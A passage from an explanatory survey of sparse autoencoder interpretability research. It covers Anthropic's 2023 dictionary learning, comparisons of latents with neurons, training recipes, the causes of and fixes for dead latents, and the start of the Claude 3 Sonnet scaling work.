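| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Bricken and colleagues explain why a sparse dictionary need not end up with superposition of its own. SAEs learn by minimising squared error, which, unlike the language-model loss, gives no advantage to a neuron with two meanings, so training does not put the same pressure on them to merge features.

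The result depends on how common the features are. If A occurred half the time and B, C and D a sixth of the time each, firing on A alone would give a loss of 0.55, against 0.61 for firing on A and B. An on-off neuron is most useful when it is on about half the time. Few features of language are present that often, so a neuron reserved for one of them would almost always be off and would give the model little information. The counterexample is therefore more relevant to real models than its artificial set-up suggests, although it doesn't prove that every neuron in a large network will have several meanings.

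### A deliberately weak algorithm

Anthropic was trying several kinds of dictionary learning when Conjecture published its results, and Trenton Bricken argued within the team for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues credit Conjecture's researchers with concentrating on SAEs at that time. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of the team that worked on Pythia, likewise describes both groups as following Conjecture's lead.

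The team chose SAEs partly for scale. It thought it needed billions of activations to cover the features of a model trained on varied text, and classical methods need a separate search for every activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes searching this way as unworkable for modern language models. The team had also found that the standard methods overfitted.

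The other reason was the worry that a stronger method would find features the model cannot use. The earlier worked example with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), shows how this could happen. Its encoder missed both features that made up the activation (0.4, −0.8). A search over pairs of directions with positive strengths finds them, because 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, −0.8) is the only pair that fits. But the model's next layer, like the encoder, doesn't run a search, so it may be unable to use the information that the search recovered. A neural network layer certainly doesn't find the exact sparsest combination in every case, because that problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

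Charles O'Neill, Alim Gumran and David Klindt later proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE encoder with one matrix and one simple nonlinear function can't recover every sparse combination, even when the activation contains enough information to do so. Such an encoder calculates the pre-ReLU values of many latents from far fewer dimensions, so it can't set those values independently. On GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, encoders with extra layers produced more interpretable latents than ordinary SAE encoders did.

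This result weakens Anthropic's argument without refuting it. If a stronger encoder finds more interpretable latents, the weaker one was probably missing something real, but what it missed might be a property of the text that the model never uses. To settle the question, researchers would have to check whether the extra latents affect the model's later computation. The scale argument for SAEs is stronger, though SAEs have another drawback: *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that two training runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries, whereas classical methods often recover the same one.

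### Latents compared with neurons

The team trusted human judgement more than any automatic measure. Adam Jermyn scored a random set of latents and neurons without being told which were which. He divided each one's activations into bands from weak to strong, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one when a person sees only its strongest examples. He scored 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons. The maximum score was 14, for a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the text and the tokens the latent promoted. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that he couldn't suggest an explanation for a typical neuron. The difference is very large, but all the scores came from Jermyn, who was a member of the team.

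Bricken and colleagues then scored many more latents and neurons with the kind of automated test used on Pythia. Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote an explanation of each one from 49 examples, then used the explanation to predict activations on 60 short passages. Its predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. The passages covered the whole range of activations from weak to strong, which made the test harder than the Pythia version, which mainly required telling strong activations from zero. In a second test, Claude judged from the explanation which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

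The automated scores have a serious weakness. Half the test passages came from places where the latent was known to fire, but in ordinary text a typical latent fires on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. When the team reweighted the scores to reflect this, many latents' scores fell close to zero, because even a few false alarms outnumber the correct predictions when a latent fires so rarely. Scores for neurons, which fire far more often, changed less. Claude's explanations were therefore good enough for a balanced test but not for picking out the few tokens in ordinary text on which a latent fires. Trivial latents can also score well. Latents from a transformer with shuffled weights had a higher median score than those from the trained transformer.

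Detailed studies of single latents provide stronger evidence, though the team chose examples that were easy to check. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. Removing the latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to its maximum makes the model write Arabic after a list of numbers. The SAE's training used no information about how the model uses its activations, so these effects are independent evidence that the latent corresponds to something in the model's computation.

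Examining neurons would not have revealed this latent. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one of them. The neuron whose activity most resembles the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Combining languages in one neuron makes sense because a passage is rarely in two of them at once.

As a further check, the team trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and a separate dictionary for it. They matched each latent in the first dictionary to the one in the second with the most strongly correlated activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The latents were therefore more reproducible than neurons, but many had no close match.

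*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses ordinary neurons to trace how a model matches verbs to their subjects. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), the resulting circuits were about as small and as accurate as circuits built from SAE latents. This result challenges the common belief that neurons are unusable for such tracing. It doesn't contradict Jermyn's scores, because a few neurons can account for most of a model's behavior on one task while each of them also responds to unrelated things elsewhere.

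### How much of the layer the latents explained

Bricken and colleagues report that the 4,096-latent dictionary recovers 79% of the layer's contribution, relative to a baseline that sets every activation to zero. A dictionary with 131,072 latents and a weak L1 penalty recovers 94.5%.

These percentages are flattering because they are measured against setting everything to zero, which is a poor baseline. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, found that on a similar one-layer model, replacing each activation with its average recovers 25% without a dictionary. Measured from that baseline, the 92% that his own SAE recovered becomes about 89%. Bricken and colleagues expect each further percentage point to require more latents than the last, because the missing features are rare.

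### Larger dictionaries divided features more finely

The smallest dictionary has one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third fires on strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the team recognized only after decoding them. Bricken and colleagues use the term "feature splitting" when several more specific latents take the place of one. Splitting continues as dictionaries grow, and one of the larger ones has more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts.

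Distinguishing letters from digits helps the model predict the next token. The tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token can't be followed by another digit. The digit latent therefore predicts almost the same next tokens as the letter latent, but not digits.

Splitting changed the team's picture of superposition. Features in the toy networks spread out evenly to avoid interference, but related latents in the language model had directions close together, probably because they require similar predictions. If the model's features come in clusters like this, a small dictionary has one latent for each cluster and a larger one has separate latents for the cluster's members. The team concluded that finding the exact number of features might matter less than it had thought, and that in some versions of the theory no exact number exists.

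The team also failed to find that number by compression, a method that had worked on artificial data. On real activations, the total information had no general relationship with how interpretable the latents were, and dictionaries with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than sparser ones. The researchers went back to reading examples, checking reconstruction error, testing on toy models and counting how often each latent fired.

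### The training recipe

Bricken and colleagues judged, subjectively, that training on more data made latents "sharper" and easier to interpret. To build the dataset, they ran the transformer on 40 million passages, took activations from 250 tokens in each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion activations so that each batch of 8,192 came from many different passages. A million training steps used just over 8 billion of them, so the SAE never trained on the same activation twice, which the team considered important for good results.

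The team listed its modifications in rough order of importance, and the top two were changes to the SAE itself. The first is the pre-encoder bias, a learned offset that the SAE subtracts from each activation before encoding it and adds back after decoding. Activations taken after ReLU are never negative, so their average is well above zero. The offset accounts for that average so the latents don't have to represent it. The team discovered that the bias was needed when SAEs without it did not behave as expected on artificial data that had an offset of its own.

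The second change is to let the encoder and decoder use different directions. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder uses the same directions, the first feature at strength 1 gives the second latent a value of 0.8, a large false signal. If the encoder uses (0, 1.67) for the second latent, the first feature produces 0 and the second still produces 1. The best direction for detecting a feature therefore differs from the direction that represents it, and the difference is greatest for features that are close together. The three base64 latents have this pattern, with encoder directions further apart than their decoder directions.

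Later items on the list include resampling, lower learning rates and a correction to how the optimiser handles the fixed length of each direction. Bricken and colleagues justify these choices with intuition and anecdotes rather than rigorous ablations. In the paper's contributions statement, the other authors write that it is hard to convey how much work Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton put into adjusting algorithms and settings.

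Arthur Conmy tried to rank the ingredients two months later, in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023). Using the one-layer model that Nanda had studied, he put the number of latents first and resampling second. Third was lowering the learning rate at the start of training and after each resampling, then raising it gradually, which Anthropic's recipe did not include. He put shuffling last. Three runs without it seemed slightly better than his best runs with it, which surprised him because Anthropic considered it important. His evidence was thin too, since most runs used about 245 million activations, roughly 3% of Anthropic's total, and he measured only sparsity and the share of the loss recovered. Still, the disagreement shows that parts of the recipe may have been unnecessary.

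### Nanda's replication

Nanda published his replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, with his code and two trained SAEs. His transformer also had one layer, but it had 2,048 neurons and used a smoother activation function than ReLU. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion activations in about 12 hours on a single professional graphics card, so reproducing this part of Anthropic's result did not require a large company's computing power.

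Nanda's results supported the main finding. Six of the first eight latents he examined, excluding those that almost never fired, seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines and made capitalised words more likely, and another fired on phrases like "and I". About 92% of the normally firing latents had directions spread over many neurons, while about 4% relied mostly on a single neuron and about 4% on two to ten. This supports Anthropic's claim that the SAE was not just picking out the better neurons. However, Nanda could not rule out that the true features involve fewer neurons and that his SAE had learned noisy versions of them.

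His measurements also supported using separate encoder and decoder directions. For a typical latent, the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. In the two-feature example above, it is 0.6 for the second latent. However, a bug had left his decoder directions free to vary in length.

In the replication, about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 11% of Anthropic's 4,096 that were dead or almost never fired. Nanda suspected that his simpler version of resampling explained the difference. Removing these rare latents reduced the loss recovered by the SAE only from 92% to 91%. Strangely, nearly all of them had the same encoder direction, although their decoder directions had little in common. Nanda found one input on which 95% of them fired.

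An SAE trained from a different random initialization produced almost the same shared direction, which suggested that the direction reflected something in the transformer. Nanda examined the text that activated it but could not tell what it represented. When he prevented the SAE from using that direction, a new cluster of latents formed around a different one. Anthropic later attributed the cluster to the L1 penalty suppressing latents before they learned a useful direction, and acknowledged that most latents in its very wide dictionaries had ended up in the same state. The largest dictionary, which had 131,072 latents, therefore contained far fewer useful directions.

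### What a larger layer would cost

Bricken and colleagues ended with an estimate for a larger model. They considered a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide, which would have a million latents. The encoder needs one weight for every pair of neuron and latent, and so does the decoder:

$$2 \times 10{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 20 \text{ billion}$$

The offsets add only about a million more. By the same calculation, the largest dictionary for the one-layer model has 2 × 512 × 131,072 ≈ 134 million weights, so the proposed SAE would be about 150 times larger.

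The SAE could also be larger than the language model it was meant to explain. In the one-layer model, the MLP layer is four times as wide as the residual stream. At that ratio, a model with 10,000 neurons per layer has a residual stream of 2,500 numbers, so each layer would have about 50 million MLP weights and, in the standard design, 25 million attention weights. Thirty such layers would have 2.25 billion weights, about a ninth of the SAE's 20 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so training this SAE, which covers only one layer, on a ninth of the model's training text would take about as much compute as training the whole model did.

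Bricken and colleagues thought an SAE might well need a substantial fraction of that text, because many features are rare. They did not know whether larger models would need dictionaries 100 times as wide as their layers, or how the amount of data should grow, and they wanted scaling laws for both. They were still optimistic, because much of the remaining work now looked like engineering and scaling, in which the large AI companies had plenty of experience.

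## Dead latents and the attempts to fix them

Wider dictionaries had more dead latents. In January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that more than half of the latents in a very large SAE could be dead, even with resampling. Researchers kept proposing new fixes until 2026, most of them before anyone had convincingly explained the cause.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Take a latent with direction $d$ and activation $z$, and write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the model's activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. On a token where the latent fires, the loss changes with $z$ at this rate:

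$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = -2\,d\cdot e + \lambda$$

Training raises or lowers $z$, whichever reduces the loss. In the earlier worked example with $\lambda$ = 0.5, latent 1 fired at 1.5 on the activation (2, 0.3), which left an error of (0.5, 0.3). The loss changes at a rate of −2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5 as $z$ increases, so training makes latent 1 fire more strongly. If a latent's direction is unrelated to the error, the rate is about +0.5 whenever the latent fires, so training weakens it until it no longer fires on anything.

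A dead latent gets no gradient. ReLU is flat below zero, so a small change to the latent's encoder weights leaves its output $z$ at zero. The gradient for its decoder direction is proportional to $z$, so it is also zero. Only a change in a parameter that all latents share, such as the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, can make the latent active again.

Dead latents still use computing power, because the encoder calculates a value for every latent on every token before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If half the latents die, the team has trained a dictionary twice as large as the one it can use. Reconstruction also gets worse, because fewer directions are left to rebuild the activation.

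Counting only dead latents can understate how much of the dictionary is unusable. Bricken and colleagues plotted each latent's firing frequency and often found two groups, one firing on roughly one token in 100,000 and the other on one in ten million. Nearly all the latents in the first group seemed interpretable, but almost none in the second did. Longer training turned more of the rare group into fully dead latents, so a count taken after a short run could be misleadingly low. High learning rates, small batches and repetitive data also increased the number of dead latents.

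### Resampling

The October 2023 procedure had six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. Calculate the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
3. Give each activation a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss, so that one with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
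4. For each dead latent, draw one activation, rescale it to length one and make it the latent's new decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights the same way, with a length of 0.2 times the average for live latents, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. For every changed weight, clear the record of past gradients that Adam, the optimiser, uses to set the size of its updates.

The short encoder vector makes a restarted latent fire weakly, and only on inputs similar to the one used to restart it, so it disturbs the rest of the SAE less. Bricken and colleagues got better results this way than by leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. But the loss still jumped after each restart, and training diverged if the restarts came too often. The last restart came a tenth of the way through the million-step run, so latents that died later were not restarted. This was good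 enough for the 4,096-latent dictionary, in which about 4% of latents were dead at the end.

### Ghost gradients

Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton at Anthropic then tried to give dead latents a gradient on every step. Their method, ghost gradients, adds a term to the loss. To compute this term, the method runs the SAE a second time using only the latents that have not fired in 2 million tokens, with the exponential function in place of ReLU. It scales their combined output to half the length of the error $e$, measures how far the scaled output is from $e$, and rescales the result to match the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss.

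The exponential is always positive and always slopes upwards. At a pre-ReLU value of −2, for example, ReLU's output and slope are both zero, while the exponential's are both about 0.14. Because the dead latents' output starts out shorter than the error, training can usually bring the two closer by raising the latents' values. Training also turns the dead latents' directions towards what the live latents fail to reconstruct.

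Anthropic's team reported very few dead latents with this method, often none, and results at least as good as resampling for the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the computation. It could still be more efficient when more than half the latents would otherwise die, because an SAE half the size, trained this way, would need about the same computation and have at least as many live latents.

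A month later the team found that a bug in its code had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so the extra term had applied to the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic's February notes also report that ghost gradients were a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. The team said it did not really understand when or why the method helped.

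Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* includes a replication by Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who tested ghost gradients on models ranging from a one-layer model to Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. Ghost gradients worked better than doing nothing about dead latents, but they usually did worse than resampling when he compared how well SAEs of equal sparsity preserved the model's predictions.

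Rajamanoharan then worked out the gradient of the extra term and found that a lone dead latent in a wide SAE gets an update orders of magnitude larger than it would get if many were dead. This happens because the method fixes the total length of the dead latents' output, so a single dead latent supplies all of it, whereas each of a thousand supplies very little. The size of a latent's update shouldn't depend on how many others are dead, so he multiplied the extra term by the fraction of latents that are dead (0.1 if 10% are dead). This brought ghost gradients roughly level with resampling.

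The same reasoning suggests why Anthropic's bug had helped. Treating every latent as dead spreads the push over the whole dictionary, which makes each latent's update smaller. If that was the benefit, it should disappear once the updates are already the right size, and it did. Results with the original term kept improving as Rajamanoharan extended the all-dead period from 0 to 100,000 steps, but the length of the period hardly mattered with the rescaled term. He presents the explanation as a conjecture, but this is better evidence than most training fixes had at the time.

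In the replication, the exponential also sometimes caused training to collapse. A latent that the code had marked as dead would occasionally fire strongly, and at a pre-ReLU value of 10 the exponential is about 22,000. The team stopped this by capping the function at one. Google DeepMind kept resampling as its default because the improved ghost gradients were not clearly better.

Google DeepMind's researchers found that SAEs trained on the toy networks of 2022 usually recovered the features perfectly with no treatment for dead latents. Because the problem rarely appeared in these toy models, where experiments were quick and the true features were known, researchers had to test each fix on language models.

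### What the rarely firing latents had in common

In the February notes, Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan also explain why Neel Nanda's replication had a cluster of rarely firing latents that shared an encoder direction. They found that these latents have almost all their encoder weight on a few transformer neurons that are only weakly active on any text.

A neuron that is nearly always at 0 can help keep a latent off in a way that the latent's bias doesn't show. The SAE of October 2023 subtracted an offset from each activation before encoding it. If the neuron's offset is 0.1, the encoder receives about −0.1 from it on nearly every token. An encoder weight of 2 on that neuron then lowers the latent's value by about 0.2 whatever the text is about, just as a more negative bias would.

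According to this account, the latents in the cluster never found a useful decoder direction. Whenever one of them fired, training reduced its activation by lowering the bias, raising the weights on the quiet neurons, and shrinking all its other weights towards zero. The direction they came to share depended on which neurons were quiet, which is why Nanda saw nearly the same direction from different random starts. If that direction was only a by-product of the L1 penalty, the account also explains why a new cluster formed when he blocked it.

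This shifted attention from reviving dead latents to the start of training, when the penalty already reduces a latent's activation before the latent has learned to represent anything useful.

### The April 2024 recipe

In March Anthropic's team withdrew several of its recommendations. Other changes, including bug fixes, had lowered the loss so much that the earlier tricks no longer made a meaningful difference. The team added notes to its January and February updates to say that its views had changed on ghost gradients, pruning, and beta1, a setting of the Adam optimizer. Google DeepMind had also tried the February tips but adopted only one, setting beta1 to zero. In its next recipe, Anthropic set beta1 to 0.9, the usual value.

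The team published that recipe in April. Writing $d_i$ for the direction of latent $i$, the loss on one activation is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

Anthropic's researchers thought the new penalty was their most important change. The old recipe fixed every direction at length one because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking $z_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to compensate. In the new formula, halving $z_i$ and doubling $d_i$ leaves both terms the same, so the directions can have any length and training doesn't need the constraint.

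Two other changes seem to bear more directly on dead latents. First, $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises to its final value over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 steps in a default run of 200,000. This gives latents time to learn a useful direction before the full penalty applies, the kind of fix that follows from the February diagnosis.

The second is that each latent's encoder weights start as a copy of its decoder direction $d$. Early in training, if the SAE reconstructs little of its input $x$, the error $e$ is close to $x$. A latent with no bias fires when its encoder weights point broadly the same way as $x$. If the decoder direction matches those weights, $d \cdot e$ is positive whenever the latent fires, and training strengthens the latent. If the encoder and decoder directions are random and unrelated, $d \cdot e$ is negative about half the time, so the updates from the reconstruction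 error cancel out and the sparsity penalty pushes the latent toward never firing.

The recipe also dropped the offset before the encoder, which Bricken and colleagues had listed first among their modifications. An SAE without the offset can compute all the same functions, since the encoder bias can absorb the difference, but it may train differently. For example, a neuron with zero activation no longer feeds a constant negative value to the encoder.

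With this recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so the team stopped using resampling and ghost gradients. It had trained SAEs with single-digit millions of latents on models of various sizes. At large sizes, the October 2023 recipe had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents. The team had not tested every change separately and had judged changes mainly by whether they consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%. The low death rate is therefore a result of the whole recipe, and its parts can't be ranked with much confidence.

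### Dead latents in the Sonnet dictionaries

A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported much higher rates of dead latents when they used the same basic method on Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, the same threshold as in April.

| SAE | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, earlier models | Up to single-digit millions | Under 1% | Nearly all |
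| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The largest Sonnet dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about 4.3 times as many live ones. Since all three SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, the rise in the share of dead latents from 2% to 65% must be related to dictionary size or to how long each SAE trained.

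Anthropic's team had named one possible cause in April, warning that the reconstruction error at the start of training grew with the number of latents and might cause trouble in very large dictionaries. To see how, suppose there are $m$ latents and the input has $n$ dimensions. The decoder directions start out random with length $r$, and the encoder starts as a copy of them. About half the latents then fire on any input, and the initial reconstruction is on average $r^2m/2n$ times the input. With $r$ = 0.1, the team's suggested default, the reconstruction is about the right size when there are 200 latents per dimension, but ten times too large when there are 2,000. In the larger case the error points away from the input, so the first updates reduce the activation of nearly every latent that fires. A shorter starting length would avoid this, and the team acknowledged choosing the length "in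 an unprincipled way".

Some latents may be counted as dead only because they represent very rare topics. A latent that fires at random on an average of one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. This probably isn't the main reason latents appear dead, since few of the rarest latents in the one-layer model looked interpretable.

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe suggests that the team still considered dead latents an unsolved problem. It uses JumpReLU, a version of ReLU in which each latent has its own learned threshold, and adds a tiny penalty for every latent below its threshold, so inactive latents always get a small upward push. The recipe also sets each latent's initial bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on any input, whatever the dictionary's size. In a dictionary of 34 million, each latent would start out firing on about one token in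 3,400. Anthropic's researchers found the penalty extremely helpful against dead latents and considered the bias setting important too. They also multiplied the initial encoder weights by $n/m$, which stops the initial reconstruction from growing with the dictionary.

### OpenAI's auxiliary loss

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues described the two main measures that had kept the share of dead latents in their GPT-4 dictionary to 7%. They initialized the encoder parallel to the decoder, an idea they had arrived at around the same time as Anthropic, and they added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which they describe as similar to ghost gradients.

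AuxK also asks dead latents to rebuild the error $e$, but it uses only the dead latents with the highest values before the activation function, typically 512 of them. The ordinary decoder turns these values into an estimate $\hat{e}$, and the total loss becomes:

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

Unlike ghost gradients, AuxK uses no exponential and no rescaling to half the error's length. It also reuses encoder values that the SAE has already calculated, so it adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training. Ghost gradients had doubled the computation by Anthropic's estimate, and Google DeepMind measured a 50% increase in the time for each update. AuxK wasn't entirely stable either, because at large scale it very occasionally produced an invalid number. When that happened, the team's code set the AuxK term to zero so that the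 run could continue.

The ablation in which up to 90% of latents died used SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. With either measure or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues did not have the resources to train the 16-million-latent SAE until its loss stopped improving, so its 7% share of dead latents might have fallen further with more training.

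The gap between 65% and 7% may not be due to AuxK alone, because the two SAEs also differed in the model they were trained on, the way of enforcing sparsity and the batch size. Gao and colleagues also trained L1 SAEs as baselines, using resampling on GPT-2 small and Anthropic's penalty warm-up on GPT-4. These baselines generally had as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer, so the older treatments could also work well, at least at the sizes in that comparison.

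AuxK has lasted much longer than ghost gradients. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders, networks similar to SAEs that predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) shows that current recipes still depend heavily on it. In three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, 61% to 83% of latents were dead without the auxiliary loss, compared with almost none with it.

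The auxiliary loss does not always revive dead latents. Many implementations apply ReLU to the dead latents' values before reconstructing the error, so latents with negative values get no gradient from this loss. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes this failure in SAEs for a model that handles images and text. Using the raw negative values instead gave reconstructions 7 to 14 times larger than the error, but a leaky ReLU, which lets through a small fraction of each negative value, worked. Dead latents also became more common in very sparse SAEs trained on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), even with the auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, but so rarely that they counted as dead, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

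### Deaths that precede training

Later work found that the shape of the activations can determine before training whether many latents will die, whereas all of the methods above treat death as something that happens during training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) compared SAEs across the layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B and found more dead latents where the activations varied in fewer directions. The outputs of attention layers and of the last two MLP layers were the worst cases. In 2023, Huben and colleagues had similarly suggested that empty regions of the activation space caused the deaths in their MLP dictionaries. The proposed remedy is to initialize the latents in the directions that the activations use.

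In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of model. They got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Where many latents were dead, a few dimensions of the activation had large values that barely changed from one input to the next.

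Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a starting weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets +10 from it on every input and always fires. With a weight of −0.01 it gets −10 and never fires. In general, if $w$ is the latent's encoder vector and $\mu$ is the average activation, its starting value splits into a constant and a part that depends on the input:

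$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance with $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists how much each dimension varies. Assuming bell-shaped variation and random starting weights, they derive the share of latents that never rise above zero:

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and $C$ is about 4.26 if the researcher checks 100,000 inputs. The formula predicts almost no dead latents at $\gamma$ = 1, about 20% at $\gamma$ = 5 and 39% at $\gamma$ = 15, which is roughly AlphaFold3's $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the share approaches 50%, because half of all random vectors point towards the average.

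TopK adds a second cause of death, since a latent can be positive and still never rank among the $k$ largest. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the formula for this cause gives 94% dead at $\gamma$ = 5 and 98% at $\gamma$ = 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the starting death rate was 0.82 for death through ReLU and 0.89 for death through TopK, where 1 is a perfect match.

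Latents that are dead because larger ones fill the TopK slots tend to recover, since the dominant latents shrink during training and others take their places. Latents whose values are always negative can recover only after the shared offset learns the average activation. On artificial data with $\gamma$ at 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK mainly stopped more latents from falling below zero as the dominant ones shrank, and it did not make the offset learn faster. This explains why it helps at moderate $\gamma$ and much less at high $\gamma$.

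The remedy is to set the offset to the average activation before training starts. This reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents and a corrected offset also captured more known biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncorrected one with 8,192 latents (73).

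Even after the activations of the genomic model Evo1 were centred, 58% of the sparse autoencoder's latents were still dead at the end of training. Four of the 4,096 directions held 99% of the variation in the activations. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction eliminated the dead latents, so an off-centre mean and uneven variation explain different cases.

### Constraining the encoder

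In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) changed the SAE itself. They found that the dot product of a latent's encoder vector $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ tends to be near either 1 or 0. Latents with a dot product near 0 tended to be harder to explain and less likely to reappear in another training run. A value of 1 makes sense because a single latent with no bias can rebuild an activation perfectly, so that $x = (w_i \cdot x)\,d_i$, only if $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$.

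Their method trains a free vector $a_i$ for each latent and adds just enough of the decoder direction to make the dot product exactly one:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\,d_i$$

The encoder can still differ from the decoder. In the earlier example of two overlapping features, the second latent had the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) and the encoder vector (0, 1.67), which avoided false signals. Their dot product is 1.67 × 0.6, or about 1, so the constraint allows that solution.

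Roughly 20% of latents were dead in ordinary L1 SAEs with about 4,000 latents. The constraint reduced this to nearly zero without resampling or an auxiliary loss, and it also worked on TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents. Brzozowski and Chung argue that their constraint removes a cause of dead latents, whereas earlier remedies treat a symptom. That claim is probably too strong, because the encoder bias remains free and a sufficiently negative bias can still keep any latent from activating. They also tested only two fairly small language models, and their largest dictionaries were a sixteenth the size of the smallest Sonnet dictionary, which had few dead latents anyway.

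### Whether understanding came first

Centring is the clearest case of a fix that was used before anyone had explained it. Bricken and colleagues, and later Gao and colleagues, started their offset at the geometric median of the data, a kind of average that is less affected by extreme values. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe dropped centring, apparently without harm on the models the team was using. Two and a half years after centring first appeared, Simon and colleagues worked out when it matters and found that most language models have little need for it.

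Understanding the problem did sometimes lead to improvements. Rajamanoharan improved ghost gradients by working through the mathematics, although the method was already falling out of use. The penalty warm-up came two months after the February diagnosis and fits it well, but Anthropic's team does not say that the diagnosis led to it. The team tended to keep whatever lowered the loss, so it could have arrived at the warm-up anyway.

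The 2026 theory also leaves the dead latents in the Sonnet dictionaries largely unexplained. Its formula for latents that are dead by ReLU depends on $\gamma$ and on the number of inputs checked, but not on the number of latents. The three dictionaries used the same activations, so they should have started with about the same share of dead latents, yet they finished with 2%, 35% and 65%. Most of those latents probably died during training. Simon and colleagues did not analyse deaths that the sparsity penalty causes during training, and they trained an SAE with no dead latents for every language model they tried.

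## Claude 3 Sonnet: 34 million features, May 2024

Until 2024, researchers had published SAE results only for language models far smaller than commercial ones, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that it did by training three SAEs on the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were using. They largely followed the training recipe Anthropic had published a month earlier, so the work was new mainly in the size of the model, the size of the dictionaries and the infrastructure for training them.

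All three SAEs are trained on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and the team expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. The team also worried about "cross-layer superposition", in which a model spreads one feature over several layers and an SAE on a single MLP layer gets only a piece of it. The residual stream is a running sum of layer outputs, so any pieces from the first half of the model are already added together at the midpoint. Pieces from later layers are still missing, and the team had no solution for those.

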